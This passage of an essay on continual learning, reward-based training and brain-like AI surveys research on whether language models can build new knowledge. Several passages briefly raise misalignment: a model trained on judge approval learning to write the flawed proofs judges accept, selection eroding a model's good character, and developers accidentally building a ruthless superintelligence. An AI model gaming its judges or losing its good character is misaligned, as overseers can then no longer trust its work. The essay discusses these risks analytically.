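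Notes already help agents. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gave agents chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts raised one model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, the success rate was close to zero with or without the playbook.

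Byrnes objects that notes only help a reader who can understand them. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of 1,000 textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safe energy of a laser pulse, but he wouldn't know what a laser, a pulse or energy was. *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes part of this point, since it predicts that real gains in intelligence will come only from training the next model. The essay makes a good case that a model could learn a company's habits and procedures from notes, but it gives little reason to think notes could support a new science.

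### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Developers can change a model's weights after release, but training on new material tends to damage old knowledge, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights help to store many different facts and skills, so a change that improves one can spoil another. One common remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them:

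new weights = original weights + B × A

Here B is a tall, narrow table of numbers and A is a short, wide one. If the original table has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold only 32,000.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to read a document and produce such a correction in less than a second. During training, one copy of the language model answers questions with the document in its context, and another answers them with only the correction. The second network learns to produce corrections that make the two copies' answers match.

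In one test, researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text. The language model could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, but with the correction it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in view.

A commenter suggested this system to Byrnes as a counterexample, and he answered that it wasn't what he meant by real continual learning. The training target supports his view, because the corrected model is meant to behave as if the document were in its context. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context, even a perfect correction wouldn't enable it to.

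Repeated corrections might do better. A model could absorb the first chapter into its weights, then read the second already familiar with matrices and use all its layers for the next idea. This would get around the limit on consecutive steps if the model understood each chapter well enough to learn from it. Training a model chapter by chapter on a subject missing from its pretraining would test this much better than asking it to recall a hidden number.

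Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used a related method to teach a model new skills as well as facts. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A copy of the model that can also see an expert's answer gives its own probabilities for each token in the unaided response.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

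Because the model learns from its own responses instead of copying the expert's words, its behaviour changes less and it forgets less. A model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in turn (chemistry questions, using software tools and medical reasoning) without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on to the next.

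Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. They compared several methods, including retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the correct article in the context.

| Method | Answers with every detail correct | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of the correct article | 91% | 100% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
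| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The high score on these questions suggests that the model could apply the new facts and hadn't just memorised answers. The method also seems to work better on larger models. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion.

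Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning, with a reward for each token equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the copy's probability to the model's. If the copy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.2, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. But this reward comes from an expert's example and doesn't measure what happens when someone acts on the answer. The method is still imitation in Byrnes's scheme, because the examples determine how the model's behaviour changes. It shows that imitation can continue after release, as long as experts keep supplying examples.

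Other researchers have redesigned the model itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reviews two designs from Google Research. Titans adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads, and change more when the input is more surprising. Hope has blocks that update at different speeds, so that fast ones can take in new material while slow ones preserve the old. In one experiment, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Learning the second normally destroyed its ability in the first, but a version with memory that updated at three speeds kept nearly all of it.

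These systems were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest model using Hope's multi-speed memory had about 8 billion. They would also be expensive to offer to the public, because each user would need a separate set of changing weights. Companies now save money by running many users' requests through the same set.

Early in 2026, *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" that year. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought that designs like Hope probably just made models forget a little less.

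*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July, compared eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights, and its results are closer to Liu's view. In one part, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. A method that rewrote the model's instructions improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only a version of self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

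Other methods worked better on other tasks. When the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, self-distillation halved its score on facts that had stayed the same, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning adapted better, with an average gain of 1.6 points. But reinforcement learning made the model worse at predicting from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, probably because such a noisy reward often reinforced the wrong answer. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years to about 62%.

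The study's teacher for self-distillation, unlike the one Shenfeld and colleagues used, was the model from the previous stage, without access to an expert's answer. This may explain why the student retained old beliefs. The model was also small and did not write out its reasoning, so larger ones might do better. All the methods could change what a model does after training, but none worked well on every kind of change. The evidence so far shows that weights can absorb new facts and modest skills, but not that a model can keep adding concepts for years.

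### Choosing what to learn

People supplied the documents, examples and rewards in all these experiments. Liu told Transformer that an AI with a human ability to learn would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. The models in the sealed box would have to do both themselves. Training on whatever they wrote would be the simplest approach, but it adds no knowledge.

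Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Developers collect a very large number of its answers and retrain it until its probabilities match them. The result depends on the temperature T, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely answers. If p is the model's current probability of answering A, then after one round:

new probability of A = p^(1/T) ÷ [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

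At temperature 1, this equals p, so the model doesn't change. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities, which gives 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Repeating the process quickly makes the model almost certain:

| Rounds of retraining | Probability of A at temperature 1 | Probability of A at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 96% |

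The model becomes just as confident if A is wrong. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this narrowing only with huge samples. In a batch of 100 answers, the share of A will typically differ from 60% by about five percentage points, and if the model retrains on one small batch after another, these random errors will eventually move the share to 0% or 100%. Byrnes first said that this kind of training would always narrow a model's answers, then accepted a commenter's correction about temperature 1.

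A better method is bootstrapping, in which the model thinks for a long time and trains only on its conclusions. Byrnes agrees that this isn't obviously crazy and might help for a while, but he expects errors to build up until the model starts getting dumber. He argues that the process can prevent this only by keeping ideas that lead to good results. He also has a safety concern, because he thinks this selection would gradually erode the model's good character.

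Human mathematics is hard to reconcile with the argument. Mathematicians built their subject over thousands of years without proof-checking software and, in its more abstract parts, with little feedback from the physical world. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes discusses the human ability to tell whether ideas are coherent and make sense. So errors don't always pile up without ground truth, because a learner with good enough judgement can catch them.

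Byrnes attributes this judgement to the brain's use of reinforcement learning and planning. He has avoided giving details of how a brain-like AI would work because he doesn't think the world is ready for one, so outsiders can't check this part of his case. If a language model could learn equally good judgement from text showing how careful people assess ideas, it could select its own training data by imitating them, and the fourth step of his argument would fail.

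That judgement would have to be very reliable. If half of a model's new ideas were good and it judged each one correctly 60% of the time, 40% of the ideas it kept would be bad. Judging each idea 101 times and following the majority would raise its accuracy to about 98% if the judgements were independent. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so most of that improvement would disappear.

### Training each generation on the last one's work

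No person has to remember everything humanity has learned, because people write it down and teach their children. A commenter suggested that language models could progress in the same way. A million copies of one Claude model might each work for a week, and Anthropic could then train its successor on the best of their experience. If a new model arrived every month, perhaps it wouldn't matter that the weights were frozen between releases.

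Byrnes answered that this amounts to continual learning with a longer gap between updates, and that someone still has to decide which experiences go into the training data. He is right that calling the result a new model doesn't solve that problem. But training a successor from scratch avoids some of the forgetting caused by repeatedly adjusting the same weights, and it puts new concepts in the weights, where Byrnes says they need to be. It also gives developers time to check the data.

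Another commenter thought that models would get worse only if developers trained them on unchecked output. Experiments, human reviewers and proof checkers could remove many of the errors first. A successor could learn methods from the formally checked proofs of 2026 with almost no risk of learning a false theorem. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey from August 2026, lists a benchmark called SkillLearnBench that tests what happens when agents learn repeatedly from their own work. The agents write and revise instructions for themselves based on their experience with 20 automatically checked tasks, and the benchmark tracks whether those instructions improve or gradually become less effective.

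Language models could plausibly contribute to new sciences for a long time without learning between releases, as long as people keep running experiments, checking results and training new models. Using these checks to select training data is consequentialist optimisation, so if this approach worked, it would support Byrnes's claim that language models need such optimisation. It would also count against his prediction that they can't keep building new knowledge at all.

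How much models in the box could learn would vary by subject. With a proof checker and the means to train their successors, they could keep proving theorems, and a realistic virtual world would let them test theories in physics. They would have far fewer ways to test their ideas in philosophy. Even in mathematics, the models would have to decide which questions were worth asking, because a proof checker accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones. In 2026, people still made many of those decisions, as when OpenAI chose the open problems it gave its model.

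## Language models powered by rewards and search

In the modified-LLM branch, language models would draw on what Byrnes calls "the full powers of consequentialism", but he doesn't say how much optimisation would count as full. We can make the phrase more precise by asking how long a task lasts before the reward arrives, how wide a range of actions the AI can choose from, how much of its training signal comes from outcomes, and whether it pursues one objective across many tasks.

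An AI that founded and ran companies, one of his examples of superintelligence, would be at the far end of all four scales. Existing systems are further along some scales than others:

| System | Time before the reward | Possible actions | Training signal from outcomes | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 2024 | One reply | Writing a message | Little | Approval of each reply |
| Coding agent, 2026 | Minutes to hours | Any command on a computer | More than in 2024, but the share is disputed | A new one for each task |
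| AlphaZero | One game | Legal moves | All | Winning the current game |
| An AI that founds companies | Years | Anything a person can do online or pay others to do | Most | One objective for many years |

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess and shogi as well as Go. It learns entirely from the outcomes of games, but making moves in those games is all it can do. A coding agent can take a much wider range of actions, although it learned its basic skills from human text. Neither has a goal that extends beyond its current task. AlphaZero would never lose a game on purpose to do better in the next one, because its training scores each game separately. A company's founder, by contrast, may accept years of losses in return for later growth.

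Early in 2026, on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes described current training as mostly imitation, with developers "sprinkling a little bit of consequentialism on top" through RLVR. Shapira called this a thin layer, and Byrnes agreed, partly because each long attempt yields little information.

That description covers only how much of the training signal comes from outcomes. Even a thin layer of outcome-based training can greatly change what a model can do, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. Developers have also moved along the other scales by giving models longer tasks and more tools. Three systems show what happens when developers add much more optimisation.

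### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, the language of the Riemann proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained it:

1. A network with 3 billion weights learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
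2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. The network suggested steps and estimated how much work remained, and a search program explored the most promising lines.
5. Lean checked the results, and training adjusted the network towards the steps that had worked.

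The translations didn't have to be accurate. If Gemini turned a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it.

AlphaProof loses one point for each step in a proof, so short proofs score best. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. A proof with two four-step parts scores −4, while a proof with parts of one and seven steps scores −7. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

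For the hardest problems, AlphaProof resumes training. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and its network learns from attempting them before it returns to the original. Its weights therefore change during use, but only to solve a theorem that people have chosen. Hubert and colleagues measured how much extra computing power helped on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. They counted computing power in chip-days, where one chip-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

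| Method and computing power per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The setup in the last row uses 360,000 times as much computing power as the one in the first and solves about twice as many problems. The main stage of reinforcement learning, which took about 80,000 chip-days, was a better use of computing power. Afterwards, the network could solve roughly 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

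AlphaProof learned mathematical language and an initial sense of which steps to try through prediction and imitation. It then learned from rewards which steps lead to proofs, and used search to find specific proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but failed on the two combinatorics problems. Each solution took two to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

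Later systems soon did better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two of them, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam. But Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, while research also adds new ones. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence would need to be able to add new concepts, and AlphaProof's training never rewarded doing so.

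### AlphaEvolve and the scoring program

AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system whose programs led mathematicians to unexpected higher-dimensional cubes, works on problems where a computer can score a partial success. A proof is either valid or not, but one way of packing shapes into a box can be slightly better than another. The system keeps a population of programs and repeats a loop:

1. It selects some of the best programs so far.
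2. A language model writes modified versions of them, guided by advice from the user.
3. A scoring program, usually written by the user, runs each version and measures the result.
4. The versions with the highest scores become the basis for the next round.

Each program in the population is usually itself a search method. It might run for 100 seconds, trying to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of possibilities that takes little compute.

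Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. By Quanta Magazine's count, it improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Most of the improvements were small. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have made any one of them in a few months, but AlphaEvolve typically took a day or two.

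The language model makes the search efficient by proposing sensible changes. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. On one problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

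The search doesn't retrain the language model, so any progress within a run comes from keeping programs that score well. People choose how programs are scored, and their advice also matters a great deal. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a plane of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points were possible. It soon began to find much smaller sets, and eventually left out about that many points. For q = 10,201, that meant leaving out about a million points rather than something on the order of 100,000.

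AlphaEvolve was best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try. Georgiev and colleagues thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. For one problem, they combined it with other systems. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Deep Think (a version of Gemini made for long reasoning) proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The proof for a four-dimensional version of the problem was too hard for AlphaProof, so people had to check it.

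### Absolute Zero and self-set problems

People chose the problems for AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) a language model wrote its own problems. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses a list turns the input 1, 2, 3 into the output 3, 2, 1. The model gets part of this and has to work out the rest, which may be the output, a suitable input or the program.

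The model first proposes a problem, and Python runs the program to find the correct answer. It runs it twice, to make sure that the result doesn't vary. The same model then tries to solve the problem several times. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct solution, and a separate reward for having set a useful problem:

reward for the problem = 1 − average success rate, or 0 if the model always succeeds or always fails

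The reward for setting a problem is 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the model solves it in six. The reward is highest for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, so the problems should get harder as the model improves.

After this training, Zhao and colleagues tested several models on mathematics, although the self-set problems were all about computer programs.

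| Starting model | Average mathematics score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The 7-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 1.8 points higher across mathematics and programming than the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Training with rewards can therefore work without human problems, but it still depends on a good pretrained model. The Llama model was slightly larger than the middle Qwen model and went through the same kind of training, but it gained less than a quarter as much in mathematics. The "zero" in the name refers only to the problems, since all these models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

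Absolute Zero is closer to Byrnes's sealed box than the DeepMind systems are, since the model generates its own practice problems. But the reward depends only on difficulty, so the model gets as much for a pointless problem as for an equally difficult important one. The model also learns nothing about the world outside Python.

Outcomes play a much larger role in all three systems than in a chatbot, but the systems work in narrow settings. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) says that systems like AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve search a space fixed in advance and check every candidate automatically. More recent agents choose their own approach and write proofs in ordinary language. To reach superintelligence, they would also need to learn from months-long work that no program can check.

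### Rewards for work that takes months

Suppose 1,000 agents each spend ten minutes on a programming task, then start another. In three months, they will produce about 13 million rewards. If each agent instead spends the three months on a single project, the group will produce only 1,000. Developers could run more agents, but they would still have to wait three months to see whether a change to the model had helped. The ProRL experiment used more than 2,000 rounds of training, which would take more than 500 years at four rounds a year.

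One answer is to estimate success before the work is finished. AlphaProof's network predicts how many steps of a proof remain, so its search can abandon a poor approach early. An AI running a company might learn to recognise a failing product after a week. But to learn this from outcomes, it would need many examples of products that had succeeded or failed. It could get a first version of this judgement from human text, but that would be less reliable in an industry that didn't exist when the text was written.

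Developers can also divide long work into pieces and check each one. Liu describes Danus, a group of AI agents that share a growing record of verified facts. Danus, running on GPT-5.5, took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to solve alone. Its successor, Pharos, used GPT-6 Astra to find a new proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry, working for 20 hours without help. Without Pharos, GPT-6 Astra had failed even with an expert's guidance.

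Liu helped build these systems and selected the examples, so the examples don't show how often the systems succeed. But they show that a model can complete several days of work without first training on thousands of five-day projects. The method depends on checking the pieces separately. A lemma can be checked without the rest of the proof, but a company may not know for years whether it hired the right people.

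A single reward at the end also doesn't show where a long attempt went wrong. If a ten-step proof fails at step eight, the reward doesn't distinguish that step from the seven good ones before it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) reports an experiment that based rewards on Lean's check of each step as well as the final result. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the model's success rate in 64 attempts rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points when only the final result counted. The extra feedback took almost no extra work to produce, because Lean was already checking the steps.

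The gain was small, and a proof can contain a hundred valid steps without getting any closer to the theorem. Still, a long attempt can provide more than one bit of information when something can check its intermediate steps. Compilers and tests of individual functions give similar feedback on software, which may help explain why AI agents improved so quickly at programming.

### Judging what no program can check

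When no automatic check exists, another language model can judge the answers. Reading an argument is often easier than inventing one, and a model can grade millions of attempts. But if the judge approves mistakes, training makes those mistakes more common.

Even a fairly good judge can reward mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. *LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions a DeepMind study of AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of 200 candidate solutions that were marked right or wrong, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". If 6.5% of a model's attempts are correct, and the judge approves 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the others, about 60% of the approved solutions will be wrong. If the judge approves only 1% of the incorrect attempts, that figure falls to 13%.

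Liu reports that careful organisation can make judges much better. In a system called OSVerify, one agent looks for possible errors in a proof and another tests whether each one is real. Running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OSVerify found a mistake in a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex had missed after 12 rounds of review. With GPT-6 Astra, it also found mistakes in each of 11 papers from OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's own model had overlooked all of these mistakes.

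These results suggest that model judges can still improve a great deal without a change of paradigm. But some of the strongest models of late 2026 approved flawed proofs. A model trained on their approval would have learned from those proofs, and might also have learned to write the kinds of flawed proof that the judges tended to accept.

Language models can also produce reliable mathematics without automatic checks. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems without using Lean, more than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved together a year earlier. It wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and former medallists graded them.

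Mathematics remains a favourable case because experts usually agree on whether a proof is correct once they understand it. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), Roger Dearnaley argued that a model trained on human writing will mostly simulate people, and that going further would require enormous amounts of new text from smarter AIs. Dearnaley roughly estimated that an AI 2.4 times as capable would need 2.4 times as much text at 2.4 times the cost per word, or 5.76 times the total cost. A postscript made an exception for fields with fast, reliable checks, such as mathematics, where AI might become far better than any person. Dearnaley doubted that this would extend to all of science and expected superhuman mathematicians long before superhuman scientists.

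The mathematics of 2026 fits the first part of that forecast. Testing a chemist's proposal may take a month in the laboratory, and a language model can't replace the experiment by judging the written description. Robots and simulators could speed up such tests, but the robots would still have to take physical measurements, and the simulators would have to represent the world accurately.

### The cost of training environments

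Reinforcement learning also requires training environments, each consisting of a task, a setting in which the AI can act and a way of scoring the result. Byrnes told Shapira that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and environments, especially for programming. He warned against assuming that models would become equally good at work that the companies haven't targeted.

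The work needed to build a training environment varies greatly between fields. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. At three hours each, a person could build about 670 such environments in a working year. AlphaProof got 80 million problems through automatic translation, and Absolute Zero's model wrote its own. A realistic environment for running a hospital or a political campaign would need simulated people who respond as real ones do, and mistakes in the simulation would teach the AI the wrong lessons.

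Language models can now do much of the work of building training environments, because these are mostly software. This makes it cheaper to build environments for many ordinary jobs, but new fields are harder. To build an environment for a science that nobody has invented, developers would have to know which results to reward.

Byrnes guessed that a coding agent would do worse than he would with an unusual programming language he had spent a year inventing and never published. He may be right about a model that hasn't been trained on the language. But a compiler could check the model's programs, so developers could probably fix this weakness in imitation by using rewards to train the model on the language, much as Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on Python.

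### Whether this route is enough

Shapira is more optimistic than Byrnes about how far language models can go. He suggested that the core of today's AI may already be so powerful that most of the remaining work is in the system around it. For example, a separate process could watch the AI, take notes and start another round of training every few days. He expects such systems to replace people in most jobs, and then to discover whatever the human brain does that they can't. On this view, language models would only need to be able to do the research that leads to superintelligence.

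One commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* expected modified language models to make progress in the sealed box. The commenter imagined filling the box with intelligent adults who can read and write but forget everything after an hour. These people might still invent a great deal if they took obsessive notes and kept finding better ways to use them. The example is a useful reply to the claim that long projects need long training tasks, since each person would work for only an hour at a time. But these adults would start with human judgement about what is worth writing down, which a language model would have to get from imitation or rewards. The commenter also expected that developers who built such a system would probably make it ruthless by accident.

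Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't claim to know whether language models can become superintelligent. On the book's website, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* notes that researchers have already overcome language models' inability to follow long chains of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to keep working around visible obstacles, and they think another approach might succeed soon even if language models don't.

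This record is a good reason not to treat any current weakness as permanent. It also supports Byrnes's either/or claim, because long reasoning became useful in large part through reinforcement learning. However, researchers overcame that limit largely by using problems whose answers a program could check in minutes. They can't count on the same method for developing a new science or running a business for ten years, because the AI would have to act well long before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

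## Paradigms proposed in place of language models

People found companies and develop new sciences even though nobody can check their work within minutes, so at least one learning algorithm, the brain's, works even when results take years to arrive. Byrnes expects someone to reach superintelligence by building an AI that works on the same principles as the brain. Other researchers want to replace language models with other kinds of AI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists such paradigm shifts as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with bigger models and more data, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself.

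Byrnes also claims in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that any paradigm able to go far beyond human data would have to get its power from consequentialist optimisation. The other researchers' proposals are a fair test of this claim because those researchers had their own reasons for their designs.

### MuZero and brain-like AI

Byrnes describes brain-like AI as a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. "Model-based" means the AI learns how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses this to plan. The actor suggests actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that from a safety perspective such an AI would have more in common with MuZero than with a language model, though it wouldn't be exactly like either.

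AlphaZero could search ahead in chess because its programmers gave it the rules. Most real problems don't come with rules that a program can use, so Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, designed MuZero to work out for itself how a game responds to its moves. It has three neural networks:

- The representation network turns what MuZero observes, such as a game screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
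- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, then predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action, which is the actor's job, and an estimate of future reward, which is the critic's.

To choose a move, MuZero simulates an action, predicts the result and continues from there, mostly exploring the lines of play that look best. It runs 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Like AlphaGo Zero, it is more likely to choose the actions it has explored most.

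Training adjusts all three networks together, using stored games. The predicted rewards move towards the real ones, and the actor's probabilities move towards the choices that the search made. In Atari games, the critic learns from this target:

value target = reward 1 + γ × reward 2 + … + γ^(n−1) × reward n + γ^n × estimated value after n steps

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the next three rewards are 10, 0 and 50, and MuZero's search then estimates the remaining value at 100. The target is then 10 + 0 + 40.5 + 72.9 = 123.4. The estimate replaces the rewards from the rest of the game, so the critic can learn from a mistake as soon as MuZero's prospects get worse.

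MuZero's training doesn't require its hidden state to resemble the screen, so it can ignore clouds that drift across a racing game without affecting the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero was not. MuZero also beat R2D2, the best earlier program that learned without a model, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

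Planning by search clearly helped MuZero learn. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its training method with one that used no search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score. After normal training, however, MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, so its networks had learned much of what the search had found.

The parts of MuZero correspond roughly to the parts of Byrnes's account of the brain:

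| Part | In MuZero | In the brain, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the rewards and prospects that follow imagined moves | Learns largely by predicting sights, sounds and other sensations |
| Planner | Searches through possible moves | Considers possible plans and carries out appealing ones |
| Value estimate | Estimates future reward | Learns from past rewards how appealing a plan is |
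| Reward | The score or result of the game | Signals mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, such as pain or the pleasure of eating when hungry |

MuZero's world model learns only what helps it predict rewards, values and its own choices, whereas a person learns something about cars from watching a stranger's car go past, without any reward. MuZero also needs a lot of practice. A version designed to learn from less experience still used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, and started from scratch on each new game.

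### The argument from the brain

Byrnes's main evidence for an undiscovered paradigm is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with almost no built-in knowledge and learns everything from vision to mathematics. Studies of people born blind fit this view, because areas that normally handle vision respond to braille instead.

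The genome is also too small to contain most of what an adult knows. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so even if the genome described only these connections, it could supply less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. It can therefore only contain instructions for building a brain that learns.

Those instructions have also proved very general. Human brains have evolved little since before farming, yet people with the same brain design later built computers and rockets. Nothing on the African savannah selected people for their ability to build rockets. One commenter objected that farming isn't such a leap, since hunter-gatherers had long burned land and encouraged useful plants, but this weakens only the farming example.

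Byrnes also points to deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a sign language with its own grammar. He says a language model trained without any grammatical text would never start producing grammar. A commenter replied that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel showed in 2017 that AI agents could invent a simple language without human examples. But those agents learned to communicate because it helped them achieve goals in a simulated world, so the experiment supports Byrnes's view that invention requires learning from results.

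The brain is proof that a physical system can learn in this way, but it is much weaker evidence of how much computing power an artificial version would need. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run a human-level AI, using a thousandth of the training computation used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, so his guess implies roughly 2.5 × 10^21. A card that performs 10^14 operations a second could do that many in under ten months.

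Another researcher put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which would keep the same card busy for 95 years. Memory could be an even bigger obstacle. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections needed one byte, the AI would fill 100 terabytes, or more than 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes each. Byrnes may be right that an AI could do the same job with far fewer numbers, but the size of the genome can't show this, because it limits only the length of the instructions for learning, and a very short program can still need an enormous computer.

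### Whether machine learning has already found the algorithm

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. On this view, the cortex is a large network that learns by prediction, much as a transformer does, and the brain is no evidence that a very different algorithm remains to be found.

Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do. He argues that if one of them were complete, people could turn it into a program that learned to speak, invent and run companies. So far, such simulations have been toy models. This shows that nobody has a full theory of the cortex, but engineers might have found its main principle without one, just as they built aircraft without understanding every muscle in a bird's wing.

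The difference in how much data children and language models need is better evidence for Byrnes's view. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while the leading language models learn from trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out, so the comparison isn't exact. But text models trained on as many words as a child hears don't come close to human language ability, and something about how the brain learns must explain the difference.

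Critics also point out that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, have matched it without clearly surpassing it. They infer that most progress comes from scale and that another architecture wouldn't change much. However, these networks all belong to the current paradigm, so their similar results don't show how well an AI would perform if it learned from different data by a different rule.

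A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, raised an objection that is harder to answer. They agreed that language models lack something, but thought it was probably an equivalent of the structures below the cortex, which help process rewards and choose actions. If so, developers could supply the missing abilities by adding parts to a language model rather than replacing it.

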